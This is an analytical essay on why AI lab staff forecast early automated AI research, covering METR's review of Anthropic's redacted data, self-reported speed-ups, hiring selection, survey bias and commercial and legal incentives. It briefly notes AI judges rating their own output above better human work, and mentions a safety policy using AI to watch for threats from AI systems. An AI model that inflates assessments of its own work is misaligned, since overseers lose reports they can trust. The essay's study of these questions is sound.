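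AI was still mostly helping people with their research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

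Suppose an Anthropic employee expects automated AI research by 2028 and gives three reasons: the company's models are improving twice as fast as before, AI is the main cause of the speedup, and nothing obvious stands in the way. An outsider can check the first reason against the published scores but has to trust METR for the other two.

Those two reasons probably matter most to the date. If AI is causing the speed-up, better models should speed up research further. If the cause was a burst of hiring or a new training method that Anthropic has now adopted, progress might continue at the same rate or slow down. As dprkay points out, the report describes one researcher's preferred explanation only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Outsiders therefore can't judge whether it is better than METR's.

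METR's judgement is still valuable because its staff saw the evidence and controlled their own conclusions, and because METR does not sell AI models. But METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out the company's central estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. It described AI as making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was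 equally consistent with a factor of 1.3.

The exact figure mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Based on METR's report, Cotra thought the company had already crossed that threshold.

### What the labs have published

Anthropic's June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement is more detailed than any of the company's earlier disclosures. Besides the figures for merged code, it reports how often Claude succeeded at four kinds of coding work, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems. Claude's success rate on the open-ended problems rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one of these problems, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic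 thought this would normally have taken two to three days.

These success rates come from another copy of Claude, which read each session and judged whether the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. AI models have tended to rate their own output above better human work, so the rates may be too high. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month. A rise of 50 percentage points is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but the 76% figure is less reliable.

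Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Five months later, the figure for Mythos Preview was 64%.

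The test deliberately used cases where the researcher had chosen poorly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If good and poor choices were equally common, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions roughly 42% of the time overall. The test is therefore evidence that models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers'.

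Progress was faster where a computer could measure the result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs did not become 52 times faster.

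Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on the automation of research and forecast that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But going from carrying out experiments to leading research may be much harder than the steps before it.

OpenAI has disclosed more about how much its researchers use AI. Their use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). dprkay estimated from OpenAI's chart that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August. Another year of monthly doubling would bring that to about $31 million a day for one person, so growth this fast can't last long.

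Heavy use also does not prove that the work is useful. OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than either measure. In November, OpenAI published a follow-up that compares spending on agents with the cost of human labour and tracks the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

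### How well people judge their own speed

Many lab staff also find their own experience of working with AI persuasive. One Anthropic employee wrote that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Self-reported speed-ups have grown very quickly.

| When | Who | Estimated speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Four researchers at frontier labs | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff at Anthropic | 4 times (median) |
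| October 2026 | Anthropic staff in informal Slack polls | About 12 times (average) |

The questions and respondents differed, so the table is only a rough guide to the trend. In the Slack polls, staff voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the best internal model made their own work. METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

A well-known 2025 trial by METR gives reason for caution. METR studied 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with it.

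The slowdown finding is out of date, because the developers used tools from early 2025 and models have improved greatly since then. After collecting newer data, METR thought developers were probably working faster with AI (METR 2026). But the new experiment was harder to interpret because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and those who refused may well have been the ones AI helped most.

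The error in the developers' self-estimates is more relevant to lab staff. The developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the median speed-up in March would fall from 4 to about 2.7, and the October average from 12 to about 8. Their error could be larger or smaller, but only a far larger one would cancel the speed-up.

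Staff surveys can understate what AI can do as well as overstate it. Anthropic used one in its February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the survey and thought it provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

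First-hand experience is probably best for noticing what AI can newly do. An engineer who watches Claude fix a crash that would have taken days learns that Claude can do this kind of work. But the engineer is much less able to judge how much faster the whole company is moving, and has no direct experience of the tasks that AI can't yet do.

### Faster people, faster research and better scores

A forecaster needs to distinguish how much faster a person works, how much faster the lab discovers improvements, and how much faster its models' scores rise. Suppose AI lets each researcher at a lab test twelve ideas a week instead of two. They were already testing their best ideas first, so most of the extra ones lead nowhere, and the lab finds useful improvements only twice as often.

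The lab's research is now twice as fast, which doubles the yearly progress from better algorithms but not from more training compute. If the two used to contribute one unit a year each, the total has gone from two units to three, so the lab's models are improving one and a half times as fast. Maya's own output is up sixfold, and if she assumes the models are improving at that rate too, her forecast will be far too early.

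Kwa argues that faster coding alone can hardly explain the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, such as planning and review, they could only double their output even if coding took no time. For output to rise eightfold, AI must also have reduced the other work, or engineers must be producing code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

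Claude now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code. In April 2026 it also made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so although it was useful, it did not save the company four years of research time. Kwa's conclusions are a personal view, and others at METR disagree with them.

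Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the connection as a loop in which more capable AI adds research labour, the labour increases the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Staff who report working faster are describing the first step, while the capability index measures the result of the whole loop. The index can also rise faster without any increase in effort because improvements have become easier to find, which Davidson thinks happened to some extent with reinforcement learning.

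Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate that AI might now need to make researchers about ten times as productive to sustain the doubled rate of progress. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This is a much larger change than giving each researcher nine assistants, because the assistants would spend part of their time coordinating.

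The estimate is close to the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's Slack polls. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the polls were very informal, and Cotra considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible. METR's estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress would be a better test, but Anthropic redacted them.

### What outsiders could have known

Much of this evidence was public before November 2026. Epoch AI had found strong signs of acceleration in three of four public measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up were also rising. Mowshowitz points out that the company estimated it at 1.5 or more in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in its report on a Haiku model.

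Raising the estimated speedup from 1.7 to METR's headline figure of 1.9 times changes a forecast little. Progress that would have taken ten years at the old rate takes 5.9 years at 1.7 times that rate and 5.3 years at 1.9 times. Someone who already believed Anthropic's reports therefore had reason to move their forecast date only by months.

Outsiders did lack some important evidence. Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that there was one jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of later unreleased models made that conclusion much harder to defend. Outsiders also had little basis for judging how much of the speed-up came from AI, and they still have to take most claims about it on trust.

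Many outsiders also did not believe what the labs had already told them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who follows the labs closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz, who had not anticipated that so many people would be surprised. Outsiders had reason to doubt the labs, because companies choose which figures to publish and their staff may overestimate their own speed. METR's main contribution was to give outsiders an independent reason to believe figures that were already partly public.

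The timing limits how much internal evidence can explain. OpenAI and Hassabis gave their dates in 2025, and METR estimates that Anthropic's acceleration began only around October of that year. OpenAI's models had started improving faster in 2024, but anyone could see that in public scores. Internal evidence may well have made insiders more confident during 2026, but when they first gave their early dates, they had seen AI speed up research only a little and were mostly predicting that it would.

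## Who joins the labs and who answers the surveys

Working in a lab may persuade people that automated AI research is close, or people who already think so may be more likely to take a job there, or both. The second effect alone could fill a lab with people who expect it soon, even if they had learned nothing since joining. Universities, surveys and forecasting panels also gain some kinds of people and lose others, so their forecasts need the same scrutiny.

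### How hiring alone could produce early dates

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 expect automated AI research in 2030 and 800 expect it in 2045. If labs hire 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, they end up with 20 people who expect it in 2030 and 16 who expect it in 2045. The 2030 group makes up 20% of the field but about 56% of lab staff. The median date is therefore 2030 in the labs and 2045 everywhere else, although nobody has changed their mind or seen any private data.

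The result depends heavily on the factor of five. If researchers with early dates were only three times as likely to join, they would make up 43% of lab staff and the labs' median would stay at 2045. Many people also take lab jobs for the pay or for their careers. If half of the staff had joined for reasons unrelated to their forecasts, and the other half as in the example, about 38% of all staff would have early dates.

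On the other hand, a factor of five could build up over several decisions. If people who predict early dates were 1.7 times as likely to apply, 1.7 times as likely to accept an offer and 1.7 times as likely to stay, they would be almost five times as likely to be on the staff a few years later.

### What researchers say about their colleagues

Some lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often move from academia to frontier labs. These researchers have presumably watched colleagues make that move, but the study didn't measure how many people moved or what those people had believed beforehand.

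The same interviews suggest that working at a lab also changes researchers' views. A former lab researcher thought first-hand experience of fast progress explained much of the divide, because people at the labs remember the objections from two and four years ago and have seen them proved wrong. All seven current lab researchers said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself. One was impressed by how openly the company's leaders raised the subject.

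By contrast, a professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a PhD student said that anyone who talked about an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Ridicule could make academics more sceptical, or just less willing to say what they expect. It could also encourage a student who expects automated AI research soon to leave for a lab, where that view is ordinary.

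Interviewees generally said their colleagues held similar views. This could be because like-minded people joined the same organisation or because colleagues persuaded one another.

Working for an AI company probably isn't enough to make someone expect automated AI research soon. A professor from China in the study said that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and mainly want to make money, and that people there think an intelligence explosion is years away. This is one professor's impression, but if it is right, the American labs' founding aim of building very general AI may affect their staff's forecasts more than the daily work does, either because of whom it attracts or because of what staff talk about.

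### The same pattern before the labs

People who worked on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers long before anyone had a private large language model. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which four groups estimated when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

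| Group | Invited | Replied | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| 100 of the most cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| Everyone | About 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

The AGI conference-goers, most of whom did technical work, gave a date ten years earlier than the highly cited researchers. The two groups disagreed more about whether machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within another 30 years. The median conference-goer put the chance at 90%, while the median highly cited researcher put it at 50%.

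The combined median of 2040 depends partly on who replied. The AGI conference-goers were 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered, because they were about three times as likely to reply as everyone else. Müller and Bostrom had helped to run those conferences, so the attendees knew who was asking. The combined median was the same as the attendees' and at least eight years earlier than any other group's.

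Some sceptics refused to answer on principle. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer, but only three did. Two gave earlier dates than their group's median and one gave a later date. Three answers are far too few to settle whether the non-respondents were more sceptical.

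Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found a larger gap in a collection of public predictions. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. These medians come from only 13 and 16 predictions, respectively, made over more than a decade. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years between the least optimistic.

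Grace argued that AGI researchers would give earlier dates "even if they are all reasonable and equally well informed". AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains why. A person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. People who forecast early dates have more reason to enter the field, so its members will tend to be optimistic for reasons other than their knowledge of AI.

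But Grace also considered two other explanations. AGI researchers might have known more, or they might have underestimated how long their own projects would take, as people usually do. Grace looked for signs of each explanation in the spread of the predictions. Underestimation should shorten every forecast by a similar proportion, whereas selection should mostly remove the late forecasts. There were too few predictions to rule out any of the three explanations, so AI Impacts treated the whole gap, about two decades, as the likely upper limit on the effect of selection.

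### Early dates outside the labs

If selection matters, other groups whose members chose to work on advanced AI should also give early dates, even without a lab's private information. Leaders in AI safety are one such group, and they do give early dates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) estimated when AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median date was 2033, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier.

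That is 17 years before the LEAP experts' date for AGI, even though the summit's definition included physical jobs and LEAP's didn't. LEAP's extra conditions, such as requiring the AI to be available to buy, could hardly explain most of the difference.

The summit's attendees share a concern about AI rather than an employer. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2090 has little reason to build a career around its dangers today, so this community probably selects for people who expect it early even more directly than the labs do. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and the 59 are only those who agreed to make their answers public. The attendees' dates are also not entirely independent of the labs', since some people in AI safety talk to lab researchers all the time.

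Early dates are also common among people who work on AI policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of its respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. But according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 93% of them had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and officials who never think about AI may have different expectations.

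Even among skilled forecasters, those who have studied AI closely have given earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares 33 superforecasters with Samotsvety, a forecasting group that had engaged much more deeply with AI. The superforecasters' median answer in 2022 was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, while Samotsvety's answer in 2023 was about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which must explain some of the difference. Samotsvety's own dates had moved much earlier since 2022, so its forecasters seem to have changed their minds in response to events, without joining a lab.

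It is hard to tell whether studying AI makes people expect more from it or people who already expect more choose to study it. Grace and colleagues met the same problem when they asked about AI's dangers. Of the respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. More thought might lead to more worry, or worried people might think about the subject more.

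### Who stays in universities

When believers leave for labs, the researchers who stay at universities are more sceptical on average, but only slightly as long as labs employ a small part of the field. In the example of 1,000 researchers, 180 of the 964 who remain outside the labs expect early dates, or 19% instead of 20%.

Suppose the labs hired five times as many people, taking half of the researchers who expect early dates and a tenth of the others. Those who expect early dates would still make up 56% of lab staff, but their share outside the labs would fall to 12%. In areas such as language models, where labs have hired heavily, departures may well have shifted opinion in university departments. Across AI as a whole, selection probably skews views more in labs than in universities.

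### Who answers the surveys

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI could have missed people who expect early dates or people who expect late ones, since 85% of those it reached did not take part. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague and offered everyone $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. But the emails linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could find out what kind of questions to expect.

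The team then used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Citation counts had no significant effect on the dates people gave, so the shortage of highly cited researchers probably did not change the forecasts much.

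The shortage of industry researchers is more relevant, but it can't explain the survey's late dates. If frontier lab staff were 5% of the people contacted and replied at about 61% of the usual rate, they would be about 3% of the respondents. Raising their share back to 5% would hardly change the combined forecast, whatever they believed.

The survey also left out some lab researchers, because it went only to published authors and some companies keep their researchers' work private.

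Another worry was that the survey might attract people with strong opinions about the future of AI. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would outperform people at every task, so enthusiasts and committed sceptics can't have dominated the sample. This makes the survey more representative, but it also means most forecasts came from people who had not studied the question closely.

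All of these checks compare people's characteristics or interests, so they can't show whether a professor who found the subject silly was less likely to reply than an equally senior colleague who didn't.

### Panels, crowds and public statements

LEAP avoids some of these problems by choosing its members, but its results then depend on whom it chooses. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the experts are prominent in their fields and include key technical staff at frontier labs. One way its superforecasters can qualify is by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy over a year of a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies. Success there shows skill at questions that resolve fairly soon, which may or may not carry over to forecasts about 2050.

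People on crowd forecasting platforms choose which questions to answer. Grace and colleagues note that the Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2039 in 2023, eight years earlier than the date their own respondents gave for machines that outperform people at every task. By 2025 the Metaculus forecast had moved to 2031. The median alone doesn't show whether existing users changed their minds or new users joined who already expected AGI soon.

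People who expect major AI advances soon are also more likely to say so publicly. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect human-level AI in ten different decades of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from the books will find only early ones. Similarly, a lab employee who expects automated AI research in 2028 has an urgent reason to post about it, while a colleague who expects it in 2050 may never bring it up. Lab staff as a whole may therefore expect it later than those who speak in public.

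### Why selection does not make a forecast wrong

People who expect automated AI research soon may be more likely to join AI labs, but that doesn't make their forecasts wrong. They may have joined because they judged the evidence well. Anyone who decided in 2021 that AI would soon write most of a lab's code had a good reason to join one, and at Anthropic they would have been right.

Agreement among lab staff is weak evidence for a view when people who already hold that view are more likely to join the labs. In the example, learning that 56% of lab staff expect early dates adds nothing to knowing that 20% of all researchers do. The staff's reasons for expecting early dates still deserve attention.

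The argument can also apply to surveyed researchers. They chose to work on AI too, and AI Impacts concluded that AI researchers in general probably give dates that are too early. The late date that LEAP's public sample gave for eight-hour software tasks fits this conclusion. But the superforecasters gave an early date even though most of them did not choose a career in AI.

### A study that could separate the explanations

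Researchers could measure selection by asking people for their forecasts before they apply to a lab and again after some of them have joined. They would also need to follow people who stayed outside the labs, because forecasts can change everywhere at once. If they followed only new lab staff, they could easily mistake a general shift, like the 13-year change in the Expert Survey's forecast between 2022 and 2023, for an effect of the job.

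The results might look like this, with invented median dates.

| Group | Before applying | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Applied and joined a lab | 2036 | 2031 |
| Applied but did not join | 2036 | 2034 |
| Never applied | 2046 | 2044 |

Lab staff end up expecting automated AI research 13 years sooner than people who never applied to a lab. Ten years of that gap existed before anyone joined, so they come from selection. The other three appeared afterwards, because lab staff moved their forecasts five years earlier while everyone else moved theirs two years earlier. Applicants who did not join are the best comparison for lab staff because they wanted the same job, although labs might still prefer candidates who are easier to convince.

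LEAP comes closest to such a study, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this could help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The institute's results do not show people who had changed employers separately, and there may be too few of them to analyse. Field and colleagues interviewed each person only once.

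A lab could run a simple version itself by asking all its applicants when they expect AI research to be automated, then asking both the people it hired and the people it rejected the same question a year later.

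## Commercial and academic incentives

Lab leaders benefit when other people believe that automated AI research is close, so their public forecasts may be earlier than the evidence justifies. Investors will pay more for a share of a company that could soon run thousands of automated researchers. Talented people want to work where AI research will be automated, and politicians give more attention to something due in 2028 than in 2050. Academics' incentives may push their forecasts later.

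Some of the sceptics whom Field and colleagues interviewed argued that labs have a reason to over-promise because they answer to investors instead of reviewers. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so Anthropic may well be able to pay, but it benefits if investors believe that the growth will continue.

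Predicting an early date can also hurt a lab, because it may invite regulation and missing the date is embarrassing. A company might well want investors to hear an early date and regulators a late one.

### How an incentive changes a forecast

Suppose Nadia runs a lab and privately gives automated AI research a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. She could lie and tell investors that she expects it in 2028. She could also say, truthfully, that it "could" arrive by 2028, and not mention 2032. Or her incentives may have shaped the private forecast itself. With nothing to gain, she might have looked at the same evidence and given 2036 as the 50% date. In that case, 2032 is her honest opinion but still earlier than it should be.

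In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei sincerely worries about AI, but not enough to delay taking Anthropic public, and that good intentions easily shift towards what suits the company. Karpf was writing about Amodei's proposals for slowing AI down, but a forecast could shift in the same way.

Believing that automated AI research will arrive soon can be convenient for reasons other than money. In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company thought it was the only responsible lab and was therefore racing to get there first. An early date supports that reasoning, because if automated AI research is two years away whatever Anthropic does, it matters a lot who builds it first, whereas thirty years would leave time to persuade everyone to slow down. An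 employee with doubts about working at a lab might therefore find the early date reassuring even without owning any shares.

Lying and sincere self-deception should leave different traces.

| Comparison | If people exaggerate on purpose | If people believe what is convenient |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private statements | Public dates are earlier | The dates are the same |
| Leaders and staff | Leaders' dates are earlier, because they do most of the selling | Little difference if staff own shares too |
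| Before and after leaving a lab | Dates become later soon after leaving | Dates become later gradually, if at all |

### Checking the predictions

Nobody appears to have published a lab leader's private forecast date alongside the public one. The closest comparison is between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR thought the public version made the company's progress look slower than the private one did, whereas hype would have made it look faster.

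Anthropic may have had other incentives in that case. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company's safety policy requires extra work once AI-accelerated progress reaches a threshold, including recording critical AI development activity and using AI to watch for threats from both staff and AI systems. A company might prefer not to cross that threshold early, and it might also want to keep useful information from competitors. The risk report is only indirect evidence about forecasts, because it contains an estimate of the speed-up but no date for automated AI research.

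The seven lab researchers in Field and colleagues' study spoke anonymously, so they could not have impressed investors or recruits. Most still saw a clear path to AI that contributes to frontier research. This is some evidence that lab staff don't deliberately exaggerate, though the study doesn't report when the seven expected such AI.

Leaders may well give earlier dates than staff. Amodei's 2025 warning about unemployment was more dramatic than what AI company employees told Karger and colleagues, but they were forecasting different things. Comparing leaders with staff is also a weak test of incentives because many staff own shares. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), Kokotajlo, for example, risked losing about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI.

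The evidence on people who leave labs is mixed. The four former lab researchers in Field and colleagues' study were more divided than current staff about whether the path was clear. People may become more sceptical once their pay no longer depends on a lab, or sceptics may be more likely to leave. But Kokotajlo still gives a very early date, and Coxon left warning that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

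People who leave AI labs in protest are an unusual sample, since someone who quits because automated AI research looks decades away has little reason to talk to a journalist. Leaving a lab also doesn't remove every incentive to predict that it will come soon, because a non-profit that warns about AI probably finds it easier to raise money when the danger seems close.

### Asking for a way to slow down

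Commercial incentives alone do not easily explain the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, because the lab employees who signed it said that automation could be close and also asked for tools to slow it down. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", and that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. In personal comments published with the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of testing AI's capabilities.

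Most of them probably risked little by signing, however. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), so signatories who worked there were agreeing with their employers. It also did not call for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

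Warning that AI could threaten humanity can also advertise it, because a system that capable must also be able to do routine office work. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Days after confidentially filing to go public, the company published the June essay suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

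Critics also doubt that the labs act on their warnings. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, for example by making its rivals adopt tests that it already runs. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused tech companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they publicly call for, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require.

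Alexander thinks the marketing theory is plainly false. Amodei was already debating the risks of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Many researchers with no lab to promote are also worried. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

This is good evidence that the leaders' fears are sincere, but weaker evidence about their dates. AI Impacts' survey respondents also take the danger seriously, yet they have given much later dates than the labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Those statements seem unlikely to be marketing. But taken literally, Hubinger's estimate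 implies only at least a 10% chance of AI that powerful by 2036, which many people with much later median dates could accept.

The filing for Anthropic's share offering also counts against the marketing theory. If danger attracted investors, the company should have emphasised it there. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. It presented "closing the loop", or AI that improves itself, as its core business plan, and warned that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do this. A company with that plan has a much clearer commercial reason to persuade investors that automated AI research is coming soon than that it is dangerous.

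### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in the next fifteen days. Both amendments changed what the company said about AI speeding up its research.

In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred, and added that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

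The policy allows for this. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework, under which the company need only "observe or expect" the doubled pace of progress, provided the trend also seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Zinner explains that by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the tested models is already finished, so a company that waited for the scores would act too late.

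An expectation is also much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The forecasts it showed METR remain secret.

Anthropic also did not tell investors that it was about to have an automated AI researcher. Its policy has a separate test for that: whether a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the second amendment, Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to doing so. A company that wanted to exaggerate at every opportunity would be unlikely to volunteer that assessment. Someone could accept it, though, and still expect a later model to meet the test by 2028.

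### What legal liability adds

The SEC does not check that a company's claims are true, as noted on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, when it takes effect, contains a false statement about something important or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A chief executive who gives an early date for automated AI research in an interview risks much less, because investors who sue over such a remark usually have to show deliberate or reckless deception.

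The law treats expectations more leniently than facts. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for it that investors would need. Liability therefore gives Anthropic a strong reason not to claim expectations it doesn't have, but does much less to correct those it holds sincerely because they are convenient.

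Liability also encourages companies to list too many risks. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a danger the company failed to mention, but they have little reason to sue over one that it mentioned and that never arrived. Anthropic's SEC filing, for example, spends 90 pages on risks (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026), including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). One more warning in a list that long would normally tell a forecaster very little.

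However, Anthropic's investors are hoping for faster research. If people bought shares expecting AI to double the company's rate of progress, and it did not, they might claim the company had exaggerated. Anthropic therefore had legal reasons both to disclose the threshold and to avoid overstating it. METR's assessment had come out five days before the second amendment, which probably made silence riskier. The filing is good evidence that the company expects AI to accelerate its research, but weak evidence for any particular date for automating it.

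### Incentives in universities

Academic culture probably pushes researchers toward later forecasts. Peer review rewards people who find flaws, and a professor in Field and colleagues' study said that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Reviewers who accept a bold claim may look naive. Academics who discuss an intelligence explosion also risk being taken for cranks.

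Money may matter too. One lab researcher said in an interview that in a university "you can't talk about this, or we'll, lose funding or something", but a lab researcher's description of academia is weak evidence of what funders do. Fear for one's career is another possible motive. A professor worried that once AI could improve itself, companies would need fewer researchers and "you become irrelevant". Someone who has spent ten years learning a skill may prefer to believe that it will stay useful. Lab researchers could lose their jobs as well, though their shares might offset some of the financial loss.

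The evidence doesn't suggest that many academics privately expect automated AI research soon but are afraid to say so. Such academics should give earlier dates when they are anonymous. Field and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity, and the academics were still more doubtful than the lab researchers. AI Impacts does not publish its respondents' answers under their names, and their dates were late too.

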